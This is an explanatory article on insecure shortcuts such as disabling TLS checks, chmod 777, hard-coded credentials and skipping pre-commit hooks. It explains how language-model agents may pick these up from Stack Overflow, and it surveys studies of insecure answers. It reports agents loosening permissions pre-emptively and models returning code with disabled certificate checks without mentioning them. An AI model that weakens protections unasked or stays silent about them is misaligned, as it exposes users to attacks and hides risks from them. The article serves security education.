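# Insecure configuration shortcuts that language-model agents copy from programming Q&amp;A sites

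## The shortcuts, the errors that prompt them and the protection they remove

An insecure shortcut is a command or setting that gets a programmer past an obstacle by removing or weakening a protection. The obstacle is usually an error message. For example, a download fails because the program cannot confirm which server it has reached, or a script stops because its account does not have permission to write to a file. Programmers can usually find a one-line answer that makes the message disappear, often on public Q&A sites such as Stack Overflow, where they post questions and vote on answers. They have long copied code from these sites into their own projects.

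Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, learn from text that includes those sites. When someone asks a model about the error, it may suggest the same line. An agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files itself until a task ends, may run it. Agents may have picked up this habit from Q&A sites, but that is hard to establish because the same commands also appear in official manuals and in a great deal of ordinary code.

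### Switching off certificate checks

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts a web connection and lets a program check that it has reached the right server. Many error messages still use the name of its predecessor, SSL. The check, called TLS certificate verification, is needed because encryption does not protect data from an attacker who controls the computer at the other end. The server presents a certificate, a small file that ties its name to a cryptographic key and carries the digital signature of a certificate authority (CA). The program then looks for the signer in its CA store, the list of authorities it trusts.

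When the check fails, the download tool curl stops with error 60, for example "unable to get local issuer certificate". Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages and data, raises an `SSLError`. Adding `-k` (short for `--insecure`) to the curl command, or `verify=False` to the Python call, removes the error.

Both options suppress the error whatever caused it, even though an innocent misconfiguration and an attack can produce the same message. The curl document *TLS Certificate Verification* lists the possible causes: the server signed its own certificate, the machine has no CA store, the signing authority is missing from the store, or the remote host is an impostor. With `-k`, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl ootw* (2020), curl no longer checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that the certificate belongs to the host name, or that it is still in date. Anyone who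 can place a machine between the client and the server can then carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, posing as the server to read and change the traffic.

Users may not expect `-k` to also affect file transfers over SSH, the protocol for remote logins, where it skips the check against the list of known servers. For SSH logins themselves, programmers use `StrictHostKeyChecking=no`, which lets the login proceed without confirmation that an unfamiliar machine is the right one. The fix is to obtain the server's real key once and compare it at every login. Piping a downloaded script into a shell (`curl ... | sh`) runs whatever arrives before anyone has read it. The fix is to save the file, check it against a published signature or checksum, and then run it. If a programmer combines that pipe with `-k`, an attacker on the network can choose what the machine executes.

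The proper fix for a certificate error depends on its cause. The tutorial *TLS and network control* uses the error to diagnose the cause and gives a fix for each case. If the name does not match, the fix is to correct the address or the certificate. If the server did not send an intermediate certificate, the fix is to repair the server's configuration. If a private authority signed the certificate, the fix is to add that authority with `--cacert`. A wrong date on the client machine can also make valid certificates appear expired, so its clock should be checked before the server is blamed.

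If a test server uses a self-signed certificate, the programmer can save that certificate and check later connections against it. An older version of *SSL Certificate Verification*, part of the curl manual, warns that this is only as secure as the way the programmer obtained the file. If an attacker is already intercepting the connection at that point, the programmer saves the attacker's certificate instead of the server's.

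Documentation differs on whether there is ever a good reason to skip the certificate check. CodeQL's *Request without certificate validation*, a rule in GitHub's code scanner, rules out `verify=False` entirely. The maintainers of the Python library Requests accept in *Advanced Usage* that the setting may be useful for local development and testing, but warn of man-in-the-middle attacks. OpenStack's *Validate certificates on HTTPS connections to avoid man-in-the-middle attacks* marks the setting as incorrect in a module's code, but advises developers to offer it as an option so that whoever deploys the software can choose the level of risk. Curl's author defends `-k` only for a first look at a server whose certificate the user does not yet have or whose configuration is broken. The user runs it with `-v`, reads the certificate details, fixes the problem and then removes `-k`. On daniel.haxx.se,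 he worries that people skip the last step and the option ends up in production scripts. The disagreement affects counts of insecure code, because a researcher who follows CodeQL counts every `verify=False`, while one who follows the Requests maintainers first has to find out where the code runs.

### A Python request behind a company proxy

Suppose a programmer writes a script that fetches order data from a supplier and sends a secret access token with each request. The script works at home but fails in the office with `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`, although the supplier's page opens normally in the browser.

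The office network has a proxy that inspects encrypted traffic for malware and leaks. Cloudflare's *What is HTTPS inspection?* describes the method as two separate encrypted connections. The script connects to the proxy, which opens its own connection to the supplier and decrypts, scans and re-encrypts the traffic that passes through. To answer in the supplier's place, the proxy needs a certificate in the supplier's name, signed by the company's own certificate authority. Administrators must therefore install that authority's certificate on every machine, as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explains in its 2017 alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*.

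They have done so here, and the browser finds the authority in the operating system's store. Requests instead takes its list from a separate Python package, certifi, which includes no company's private authority. Other tools have the same gap. The package installer uv uses a bundled copy of the list kept by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, unless the user chooses the system's store. Astral, which makes uv, gives a mandatory company proxy as a reason to do so. According to pip's *HTTPS Certificates*, Python's standard installer began to use system certificates by default only in version 24.2. One user who asked for this on GitHub described an employer that decrypts traffic and puts its own authority on staff machines.

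The shortcut is `requests.get(url, verify=False)`. The proper fix is to save the company's CA certificate in a file and give Requests the path, either in the call (`verify="/path/to/company-ca.pem"`) or for every request through the environment variable `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`. Alternatively, the Truststore package makes Python check certificates against the operating system's certificate store.

The environment variable can fail in two ways. It replaces the default list of authorities, so a file that holds only the company's authority breaks connections to any site that the proxy passes through without inspection. A file that also includes the default authorities avoids this. Requests also ignores the variable for prepared requests, which a program builds first and sends later, unless the code explicitly merges the environment settings. A programmer who has applied the right fix may therefore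 see the old error again and be tempted to try `verify=False`.

If the script contains `verify=False`, an attacker on the office Wi-Fi, positioned between the script and the proxy, can present a self-signed certificate in the supplier's name, and Requests will accept it. The attacker can then read the token, use it to place orders, and alter the data sent back to the script. On a hotel network there is no company proxy and no certificate error, but the setting is still in the code, so an attacker there can do the same.

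If the programmer instead adds the company's certificate authority to the script's trusted list, the same attempt fails with an `SSLError` before the script sends the token. The attacker would need a certificate from an authority on that list, and he does not have the company's signing key.

Some risk remains under either setting. Whoever controls the proxy can read everything that passes through it. The script cannot check the second connection, from the proxy to the supplier, and CISA reports that many inspection products fail to verify the server's certificate properly before they pass data on, so an attacker on that connection may succeed whatever the Python code contains. A thief who stole the company's signing key could impersonate almost any site to the machines that trust it. The fix therefore gives less protection than a direct connection, but unlike `verify=False`, it blocks everyone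 on the path who has neither the signing key nor control of the proxy.

### chmod 777

On Linux and similar systems, every file has an owner, a group of accounts, and permissions for each. A program running under the wrong account gets a `Permission denied` error when it tries to write to a file. Running `chmod 777` on the file usually clears the error.

The three digits set permissions for, in order, the file's owner, other accounts in the file's group and all remaining accounts, according to GNU's *Numeric Modes*. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted: 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing (or, for a directory, entering it). Mode 640 lets the owner read and write (4 + 2), lets the group read, and gives everybody else nothing. Mode 777 gives every account on the machine all three permissions, and 666 gives every account all but execution. Setting a numeric mode also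 normally overwrites the earlier permissions with a single command, even if they were carefully chosen.

Overly broad file permissions remove the separation between accounts. *CWE-732*, an entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of security weakness, describes the consequences. An attacker with any account can read passwords in a configuration file, delete database records, or replace a program that everyone may write to with a malicious one and wait for somebody to run it. Write permission on a directory covers adding and removing files, so an account that cannot change a file can often delete it and put another in its place.

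MITRE's entry includes a small script that records whether a website is up. Each time it runs, the script gives all accounts access to its log file before writing to it. MITRE guesses that this may be because another process with different permissions had blocked an update. If two accounts need the file, the fix is to give access only to them by putting both in a common group, assigning the file to that group and setting its mode to 660. If only one account needs the file, changing the owner is enough.

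A loose permission may also be a precaution, set before any error appears. MITRE describes developers who open permissions wide so that the first run goes smoothly, then tell administrators to tighten them in a manual that administrators often do not read. Agents also loosen permissions in advance. Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, recorded agents as they installed and configured software. One agent created a database directory and set it to 777 in the same line, and another created a log file and set it to 666, both before anything in those lines had failed.

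### Passwords written into code

When a database rejects a login, or a program stops because its password setting is empty, the quickest way past the error is to type the password into the source file. The password is then a hard-coded credential, which means a password, key or token written directly into code, a script or a configuration file.

Once a password is in the code, anyone who can read the code can log in. If the code is a product, every customer's installation shares the password, and MITRE points out that a worm can exploit this across organisations. Kozak and colleagues also count passwords that an agent types as part of a command, because other processes on the machine can read a command's arguments. In one of their examples, the agent creates a database user with the password visible in the command and permits logins from any host.

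If the project uses Git, the usual system for recording versions of code, deleting the line later does not remove the password from the project's history. Each commit in Git is a snapshot of the project with an identifier computed from its content and its predecessors. A deletion adds a new snapshot and leaves the old ones unchanged. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* therefore recommends revoking or replacing the secret first, since the old snapshots matter much less once the password no longer works. Tools can rewrite the history, but they change the identifiers of the altered commits and every commit built on them, which can disrupt open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). They also do not reach other copies of the repository. GitHub notes that the old commits may survive in any clone or fork, and that anyone who knows a commit's identifier may still be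 able to open it directly.

Credentials belong outside the code. MITRE recommends storing them in an encrypted file or database that outsiders and other local users cannot access, or, where encryption is impossible, using the tightest permissions available. Many programmers use environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Kozak and colleagues instructed their automatic detector to treat these as secure storage, but the maintainers of Requests strongly discourage keeping a username and password in one. An environment variable stays out of the Git history, but any program started from the same session can normally read it.

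### Silencing the tools that would object

A linter is a program that reads code without running it and reports likely faults. A pre-commit hook is a check, often a linter, that Git runs on the programmer's machine before it records a change. If the check fails, Git does not record the change, but `git commit --no-verify` records it anyway. A programmer can also silence the linter by adding a comment to the code or deleting the rule from the linter's settings.

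Switching off a linter or a pre-commit hook removes warnings about other weaknesses. Astral's *request-with-no-cert-validation (S501)* is a linter rule that flags `verify=False`, so someone who switches the linter off to get a commit through may also commit a disabled certificate check without noticing. `--no-verify` skips all the pre-commit checks at once. A person who uses it to avoid a complaint about line length also skips the search for passwords, if the hook includes one, and that search is the last chance to stop a password before it enters the commit history.

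The fix is to repair the line the tool reported. If the report is wrong, a comment can exempt that one line from that one rule and give the reason. MITRE expects automatic scanners to raise false alarms about file permissions, since a file on a public web server is meant to be readable by everyone. Many linter rules concern only layout, and switching those off doesn't reduce security. A skipped linter is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a disabled certificate check, and a count that combines the two is hard to interpret.

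### How serious a given shortcut is

The same command can be harmless or dangerous, so a list of forbidden commands will not separate the safe uses from the unsafe ones. It helps to ask whether the protection caused the error. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Stack Overflow in which it did not. A programmer reads web addresses from a text file, fetches each with `verify=False`, and wonders why the saved addresses end in a stray `%0A`. The stray characters come from line breaks in the file, and removing those fixes the problem. The disabled check is unrelated to the error, so there is no reason to leave it off. A shortcut can also fail to fix the error it was meant to fix. If a write fails because the disk is mounted read-only, `chmod 777` will not help, and if the command succeeds on a file wrongly suspected of causing an error, it adds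 a security hole without fixing that error.

The shortcuts also differ in how long they last. Typing `curl -k` once to look at a certificate weakens one transfer, but the same option in a nightly backup script weakens a transfer every night until someone notices and removes it. In Requests, `verify=False` in a single call covers only that call, while `session.verify = False` covers everything the session sends afterwards. A file mode stays until someone changes it. Removing a password from Git may require the cooperation of everyone who ever copied the project.

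Who can reach the system matters as much, and `chmod 777` is the clearest example. A programmer might run it on the directory `/data` inside a container, an isolated environment started for one test and then deleted. The container may run a single program under one account with full rights, so no other account can abuse the open directory, which is gone in ten minutes. On a university server with two hundred accounts, the same command lets every student read the data, delete it, or leave a doctored file for the next program to load. MITRE describes the underlying error as a developer assuming a single-user machine when the software later runs somewhere else. That assumption is easy to make in a container. If `/data` is a host directory shared with the container, the new permissions apply on the host as well. And if the command is in the file the team uses to build its containers, it may reach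 production with the next release.

This ambiguity affects measurement. Kozak and colleagues had experts label 500 single steps from their agents' records, and the experts judged 18 of them insecure. The automatic detector found 11 of the 18 (61 percent), with no false alarms. Most of the steps it missed violated strict production standards but arguably suited a test environment. One command in their examples, which could reasonably be labeled either way, skips the SSH host-key check for a login to 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself, to see whether a tunnel works.

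Finally, it matters whether the agent tells the user about the shortcut. A programmer can act on "I turned off certificate checks for this call; add your company's authority before you deploy", but not on "fixed the connection error". In the `%0A` case, Sajadi and colleagues report that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, models from 2023 and 2024, all explained the stray characters correctly and did not mention `verify=False`. The weakness was already in the code the models were given, but they returned it in working code, which left the user with less reason to look at it again.

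### Suggesting a command and running it

Those three models were acting as coding assistants, language models that suggest code or answers for a person to use or reject. The person has to read the answer, copy it and run it before it has any effect, and may notice the odd-looking option along the way. An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command, for up to a hundred rounds per task in the set-up that Kozak and colleagues used. If the model responds to a certificate error by adding `verify=False`, the setting goes into the file and the task continues without anyone having to paste anything. Some products ask a person to approve each command, but someone who approves dozens in a row does not read them as closely as someone who went looking for one answer. In tests, agents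 take an insecure shortcut in a minority of runs.

A shortcut from a Q&A site can reach the model in two ways. One is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of existing text and code. If answers that quote a certificate error often continue with `verify=False`, the model learns to predict that setting after the error. The other is the context, which is everything the model reads during a task, including its instructions, the project's files, error messages and web pages it opens. Whatever its training contained, an agent has the shortcut in its context if it searches for the error and opens a Stack Overflow page with the answer, or if it works in a project where a programmer pasted the line years ago. Other sources can supply the shortcut by both routes. The Requests manual includes a call with `verify=False`, with a warning just below,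 and the linter rule against the setting includes one too.

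## Insecure answers on Stack Overflow and what programmers did with them

In Java, the main language of Android apps in the early 2010s, the nearest thing to `verify=False` is an empty trust manager. A trust manager checks a server's certificate and should raise an error if the certificate is bad. If the programmer leaves its checking method empty, it never raises an error, and the app accepts every certificate, including an attacker's. Stack Overflow users have repeatedly posted this code in answers to questions about connection errors. Researchers found the same code in about one in seven of the free Android apps they examined, but it is harder to show that the apps' programmers got it from Stack Overflow.

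### How researchers labelled the snippets

In March 2016, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues downloaded every Stack Overflow post for *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) and kept the 818,572 questions tagged "android" and their 1,165,350 answers. They searched these posts for snippets (short pieces of example code) that call a security library, for instance to encrypt data or open a TLS connection, and found 3,834 distinct snippets, 2,474 from questions and 1,360 from answers.

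Two reviewers read each answer snippet, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled a snippet insecure if pasting it into an app would create an obvious vulnerability. Examples are a trust manager that accepts every certificate, a hostname check that always returns true, an encryption key written into the code, and an outdated cipher. They labelled a snippet secure if it fell short of best practice but was not easy to exploit, or if its security depended on a value the programmer still had to supply.

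By this cautious standard, 420 of the 1,360 answer snippets (31 percent) were insecure. Another 342 called a security library for purposes unrelated to security, as a program might when it uses a hash function to organise data. The researchers counted these snippets as secure, and excluding them raises the insecure share to about 41 percent.

TLS snippets were insecure much more often than average, at 277 of 431 (64 percent). A good reason to write a custom trust manager is to make an app accept only its own server's certificate, but none of the answer snippets did this. Every custom trust manager the reviewers found was empty.

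The researchers trained a classifier on the labelled answers and used it to label the question snippets. It represents each snippet by the words in its code, gives less weight to words that occur in most snippets, and uses the boundary that best separates secure from insecure examples. It does not analyse what the code does. In the best of five test rounds, it found 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. It labelled 741 question snippets insecure, bringing the total labelled insecure across questions and answers to 1,161 of 3,834, or 30 percent.

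Fischer and colleagues left questions out of the training data because they expected programmers to copy mainly from answers and thought question code would add noise. The test snippets also all came from answers, so the classifier's accuracy on questions is unknown. This matters less for the app counts below, because the researchers manually reviewed the snippets found in apps.

### Searching compiled apps for copies

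Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, so searching them for a snippet's text would not work. The researchers converted the snippets and the apps into the same intermediate code, a simplified form between what a programmer writes and what a machine runs. Many snippets are fragments that refer to things defined elsewhere, so a tool filled in the missing types as best it could. The conversion succeeded for 1,293 answer snippets and 1,668 question snippets. Most of the others contained too many errors or mixed code with ordinary text.

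The next step was to draw a graph for each method, which in Java is a named block of code. Each instruction is a point in the graph, and a line connects two instructions if one uses data from the other. Renaming a variable or inserting an unrelated line leaves most of the graph unchanged, so lightly edited copies still look alike. Comparing graphs directly would take far too long for more than a million apps. The researchers therefore split each graph into its independent parts and summarised each part as a list of numbers. For each type of instruction, the list gives how many there are and the largest number of lines leading out of any one of them. For two lists x and y, the similarity is

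J(x, y) = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The formula adds up the smaller number at each position and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If a snippet has the list (5, 4, 3) and part of an app has (5, 4, 4), the similarity is 12/13, or about 0.92, which counts as a match because the threshold was 0.91.

Short snippets can reach that threshold by chance, so the researchers added stricter conditions. The app's method also had to contain all of the snippet's constants, such as the name of a cipher, and all of the snippet's calls to security libraries. If the snippet had several methods, their matches had to belong to the same class in the app.

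Of 1,305,820 free apps, 196,403 (15 percent) contained at least one insecure snippet. One snippet, an empty trust manager, appeared in 180,388 of them, and all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. For TLS code, 183,268 apps matched an insecure snippet and only 441 matched a secure one. The apps with insecure snippets included 4,243 finance apps, from which an attacker who can read the traffic may get bank details.

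### How far the matches show copying

The evidence of copying is weakest for the most common snippet, the empty trust manager. An empty method has no instructions to compare, so the researchers identified these trust managers by the names of their three methods, which Java prescribes for this kind of trust manager. A programmer who had never visited Stack Overflow but had decided to switch the check off would write code that matched. Apps also include libraries by other programmers, so one empty trust manager in a popular library could appear in thousands of apps. A distinctive constant would be much better evidence. Two programmers are unlikely to independently choose `ThisIsSecretEncryptionKey`, one of the example keys that the reviewers saw on Stack Overflow.

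Some of the insecure code found in both apps and Stack Overflow posts may have started in someone's project and been posted later, or come to both from an older tutorial. Of the apps with insecure TLS code, 182,659 matched a snippet in a question and only 22,040 matched one in an answer (some matched both). People who ask for help usually paste the code that is giving them trouble.

Fischer and colleagues accept that their method does not prove where a snippet came from. But they think Stack Overflow is the likely source, because it was the most popular site of its kind and because widely viewed snippets turned up in more apps. When they ranked the insecure snippets by the number of apps that contained them, answers in the top quarter averaged 11,915 views, against 7,805 in the bottom quarter. Copying would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if a common problem drew many readers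 to a page and led many programmers to write the same workaround independently.

Some programmers disable a check themselves during testing. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fahl and colleagues, who found developers who had switched off TLS protection while testing an app and forgotten to switch it back on before release. The 2017 count of 196,403 apps doesn't distinguish these cases from those in which a programmer pasted an answer. It shows that code on Stack Overflow and code in apps share the same fault on a very large scale, which makes copying plausible but doesn't establish how many of the apps' programmers copied from the site.

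The same method also found that 73,839 apps contained a secure snippet related to security. For hash functions, 4,012 apps matched secure code and 14 matched insecure code. For public-key encryption, 698 apps matched secure code and 114 matched insecure code. The counts were nearly level for shared-key encryption, with 19,452 apps matching secure code and 21,239 matching insecure code. If these programmers did copy, some probably ended up with better code than they would have written alone, though the counts cannot show how many.

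### Warnings, votes and duplicate answers

Other users can help readers of an insecure answer by commenting, voting it down or adding a better one. But Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with a warning in the comments appeared in more apps than those without one. The most common empty trust manager had such warnings. Insecure answers with a warning also had higher scores, averaging 15.5 compared with 6.2 for those without.

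Warnings may deter some programmers even if insecure answers that carry them are often copied. A popular answer has more readers, so more people copy it and more people notice the fault. The count also leaves out anyone who read the warning and decided not to use the code, because an app can't show that decision.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined how the Stack Overflow community treats secure and insecure answers. They collected 25,855 snippets that probably concerned Java security. Because that was too many to read, they used a program that detects near-duplicates to keep only code that occurred at least twice. They labelled the remaining 8,690 snippets by hand and counted an answer as insecure if it contained any insecure snippet. By this measure, 785 answers were secure and 644 (45 percent) were insecure.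 Answers with duplicated code also had more views than the rest, so the 45 percent describes repeated, widely read advice rather than all Java security answers.

Of the 505 answers about TLS, 355 (70 percent) were insecure. The researchers applied that label to answers that allowed an outdated TLS version or cipher as well as those that switched off a certificate check, so the share that tells readers to accept any certificate is probably lower.

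The insecure answers appear to have been more popular than the secure ones. Their mean score was 14, compared with 5, and they averaged about 36,500 views, compared with 18,700. Groups of near-identical insecure code had 3.8 members on average, and secure groups had 3.0.

The statistical test for scores gave a p-value of 0.97, far above the usual limit of 0.05, so there is no evidence that a typical insecure answer outscores a typical secure one. A few very popular answers can raise an average by themselves. In the earlier Android data, secure answers scored slightly higher than insecure ones, 4.8 against 4.4.

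The difference in views was statistically significant but small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.10. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure answer has more views than a randomly chosen secure one, minus the probability that it has fewer. If there were no ties, a delta of 0.10 would mean that the insecure answer had more views in about 55 of 100 such pairs. For the size of duplicate groups, the delta was 0.13. Stack Overflow also counts views for a whole thread, so secure and insecure answers to the same question have the same view count. Insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had more time to collect views.

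Votes do not clearly favour insecure answers, but they do not help readers avoid them either. The questioner's acceptance of an answer is no better a guide, since 239 of 536 accepted answers were insecure, almost the same share as among all answers. Users with at least 20,000 reputation points, whom the site calls trusted users, wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of those were insecure. Many of these users had presumably earned their points on other subjects.

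Chen and colleagues think that users voted for the empty trust manager because it is simple and removes the connection error. A proper solution needs the right certificate and more complicated code. A reader can tell within a minute whether the error is gone, but the app behaves the same with or without the certificate check until someone attacks it.

Stack Overflow gives an answer's author ten points for each upvote, so users can also gain points by posting the same code under several similar questions. The researchers found 109 users who had reused code in this way, some of it secure and some insecure. One Android expert had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without knowing about the weaknesses. The researchers found nobody who seemed to be misleading others on purpose.

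The largest group of insecure duplicates consisted of 32 answers with TLS code that accepted any certificate. The questioners had marked 13 of them as accepted. One answer included a warning not to use the code in production, six others had at least one comment about the weakness, and the remaining 25 had no warning.

Users sometimes correct insecure answers. In 2011, a questioner who wanted a simple way to encrypt text in Java accepted an answer that used DES, an insecure cipher. Commenters pointed out the problem, and in 2013 another user posted a secure alternative. Chen and colleagues found only a few secure answers like this one. The insecure answer usually stays on the page, so a correction doesn't help people who copy the first code they see without reading the whole thread.

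The mix of advice improved somewhat after the early years. Insecure answers outnumbered secure ones in 2008, 2009 and 2011, and made up between 41 and 47 percent in every other year up to 2017. Changing standards explain part of the improvement, though they do not excuse code that accepts every certificate. Many of the oldest answers use the hash function MD5, which the researchers counted as insecure, and some of that advice was common when it was written.

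### Why the insecure share ranges from below 1 percent to 70 percent

*Snakes in Paradise?* (Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz, 2019) found a much lower rate in Python. Of 44,966 Python-related answers, 7.1 percent contained at least one insecure coding practice, and the rate was 9.8 percent among the 7,444 accepted answers. Like Chen and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues found that a user's reputation did not predict whether their code was secure.

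Those answers contained 529,054 blocks of code, nearly twelve per answer. If each insecure answer had one insecure block, about 3,200 blocks would be insecure, or 0.6 percent of the total. This rate and the 30 percent for Android have different denominators, so the gap between them does not show that Python programmers give much safer advice. The Android researchers kept only code that called a security library. Most Python code on Stack Overflow sorts lists, reads files or draws charts, and it cannot contain an insecure certificate check because it makes no connection.

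Fischer and colleagues found 420 distinct insecure snippets in Android answers on Stack Overflow. They make up 31 percent of the 1,360 answer snippets that call a security library. Compared with all 744,166 Android answers that contain code, the figure is about 0.06 percent.

The rate also depends on which faults researchers look for. The most common problem in the Python answers was code injection, a serious weakness that lets someone's input run as part of the program. Code injection is not a shortcut for getting past an error message, and neither are many of the insecure Android snippets, such as those with weak ciphers.

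Even within one language, the results of a count can depend heavily on which faults it covers and what kind of text it searches, as a study of Gists shows. Gists are short files that programmers share on GitHub outside a full project. *Share, But Be Aware* (2019) searched 5,822 public Python Gists for 13 types of security smell, meaning patterns that signal a possible weakness without proving one. About 31 percent of the Gists had at least one smell, and the smells included 689 hard-coded secrets.

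| Study | What the researchers examined | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 3,834 distinct Android snippets that call a security library | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,429 answers with duplicated Java security code | 45% |
| Chen and colleagues | The 505 of those answers that concern TLS | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 44,966 Python-related answers | 7.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 529,054 blocks of code in those answers | At least 0.6% (calculated from the row above) |
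| *Share, But Be Aware* | 5,822 public Python Gists | 31% with a possible weakness |

The TLS figures are the most relevant to someone with a certificate error. The rate of insecure code was 64 percent in the Android answers and 70 percent in the duplicated Java answers. Both figures come from Java code of the 2010s, and both count an unread answer the same as one with half a million views. Which answers programmers see depends largely on a search engine. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) note that most developers start looking for example code on Google, and they study how it ranks secure and insecure code from Stack Overflow. A single insecure answer at the top of the results for a common error could reach more people than hundreds of secure ones further down.

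### What happened when researchers chose the source

Counts of answers and apps cannot show what would have happened without Stack Overflow. Programmers who rely on it may be less experienced or more pressed for time than those who read the manual, and might have written insecure code anyway. An experiment can deal with this problem by randomly assigning people to different sources. Experience and time pressure should then be similar across the groups, so a large difference in their code probably comes from the source.

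In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) ran a laboratory experiment in which 54 participants, a mix of students and professional Android developers, wrote code that had to be both functional and secure. They also surveyed 295 developers, most of whom used search engines and Stack Overflow for security problems.

Developers who used Stack Overflow did worse on the security tasks than those who used the official Android documentation, according to the University of Maryland, where two of the researchers worked. Fischer and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the experiment, report that the Stack Overflow users produced the least secure code but also the most functional.

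This experiment is stronger evidence than the app counts that Stack Overflow itself makes code less secure, because the participants did not choose their own source. However, it divided only 54 people among several sources, so a few unusually skilled participants in one group could shift the result noticeably. The difference may also be smaller at work, where programmers can check Stack Overflow code against the manual. Because the experiment compares Stack Overflow with other sources of help, it does not show that Stack Overflow users would have written safer code with no help.

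The result for working code helps explain why programmers return to Stack Overflow despite the security risk. A developer who uses only the manual may write a secure app that can't connect to anything, which an employer won't accept. Telling developers just to avoid Stack Overflow would therefore make it harder for them to produce working code. They need a source of code that is as easy to use as a Stack Overflow answer and as secure as the manual.

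### Shell commands and configuration advice

Nearly all of this research concerns code that calls encryption and TLS libraries, most of it in Java. It covers one of the main shortcuts well, since an empty trust manager turns off certificate checks just as `verify=False` and `curl -k` do. It does not cover file permissions, SSH host keys or skipped commit checks. No one seems to have published a count of answers that recommend `chmod 777` or `curl -k` on Stack Overflow or on its sister sites Server Fault (for system administrators) and Ask Ubuntu (for Ubuntu Linux users).

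*Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, describes a web server that cannot deliver a page because its account, `apache`, is not allowed to enter one of the directories above the file. The paper says online forums commonly suggest running `chmod 777` on the home directory and everything below it, but does not say how often. Giving `apache` permission to enter that one directory would be enough. In another case, the most upvoted answer to a question about a page that the Apache web server would not display told users to switch off Apache's access control completely.

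Researchers have studied the questions on these sites more than the answers. In *From Paranoia to Compliance*, Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues analysed 316 posts about making systems harder to attack, taken from the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. Access control was among the subjects that caused the most trouble. The researchers read the answers only for context and did not label them secure or insecure. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, describes a similar result for questions about cloud services, where authentication and access control were the most common difficulty. Both findings suggest that many people ask the kind of question to which `chmod 777` is a tempting answer, but it is not known how often they get that answer.

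The closest figure for linters covers style violations in posted code, not advice to switch linters off. *Python Coding Style Compliance on Stack Overflow* (2019) found at least one style violation in 93.87 percent of 407,097 Python snippets, with an average of 0.7 violations per statement. A programmer who pastes such code into a project with a strict linter is likely to get warnings, and may be tempted to silence the linter or commit with `--no-verify`.

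The best evidence on permissions comes from *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu and colleagues, 2017), a study of how administrators respond when users or programs are wrongly refused access. According to Busch and colleagues, it examined 486 real cases, some of them from Stack Exchange posts. In 38.1 percent of cases, a figure cited by Shen and colleagues, the administrator introduced a security misconfiguration while solving the problem, often by granting too much access.

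Many of these mistakes came from trial and error. Administrators could not tell from the error message which permission was missing, so they loosened one setting after another until access was no longer denied. Users complain when they cannot open a file but rarely report having access to too many, so the administrator is unlikely to learn that the last change went too far.

Shen and colleagues tested whether better information would help by giving 11 professionals and 9 graduate students five real access problems to solve. Their tool lists the settings that caused the refusal, several ways to change them, and what else each change would allow. With the tool, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44 percent to 2 percent, and participants found the cause in 62 percent less time. This suggests that many people open permissions too widely because they can't see a narrower solution. They may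 find `chmod 777` on a forum, but they can also reach it by loosening permissions until the error disappears. An agent that responds to error messages the same way could do so too.

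## What language models answer when asked programming questions

ChatGPT's answers to Java security questions contain weaknesses about as often as answers on Stack Overflow do. In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared 108 code snippets from each source and found at least one weakness in 87 of ChatGPT's and 83 of Stack Overflow's. Most of the individual weaknesses differed between the two sources, so ChatGPT was not simply reproducing the posted answers.

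### The same questions put to ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

Hamer and colleagues started from the 1,429 Java answers that Chen and colleagues had labelled, which date from 2008 to 2017. They scanned the code with CodeQL, which needs Java code that compiles, and only 216 of the 3,739 snippets in those answers did. For each of these, they sent ChatGPT (a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) the full text of the question and asked for a compilable Java snippet. They kept the 108 pairs in which ChatGPT's code also compiled. Requiring code to compile removes most of the short answers that tell a programmer to change one setting, because such fragments rarely compile by themselves, so the comparison covers small complete programs better than one-line fixes.

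CodeQL reported 302 weaknesses in the Stack Overflow snippets and 248 in ChatGPT's, 18 percent fewer. The difference between the totals is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but that test treats every weakness as a separate observation, and a single snippet can contain many (one from Stack Overflow had 24). A paired test, which compares the two snippets written for the same question, gives a p-value of 0.25, so there is no good evidence that ChatGPT's answer to a typical question is safer.

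The researchers counted each type of weakness once per snippet to see whether ChatGPT and Stack Overflow had the same ones. They found 158 in ChatGPT's snippets and 183 in Stack Overflow's. Of the 274 different ones in all, 67, about a quarter, appeared in both. The overlap would have been close to 100 percent if ChatGPT had reproduced the posted answers, including their weaknesses. It may still have copied from elsewhere, such as another answer in the same thread or a tutorial.

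Learned habits would produce a different pattern of weaknesses from copying, because the model would write new code of the kind that usually follows such a question. Suppose half the posted answers about encryption use an outdated cipher and a third have the key written into the code. A model that had learned both habits would show each weakness about as often as the posted answers do, but in many cases on different questions.

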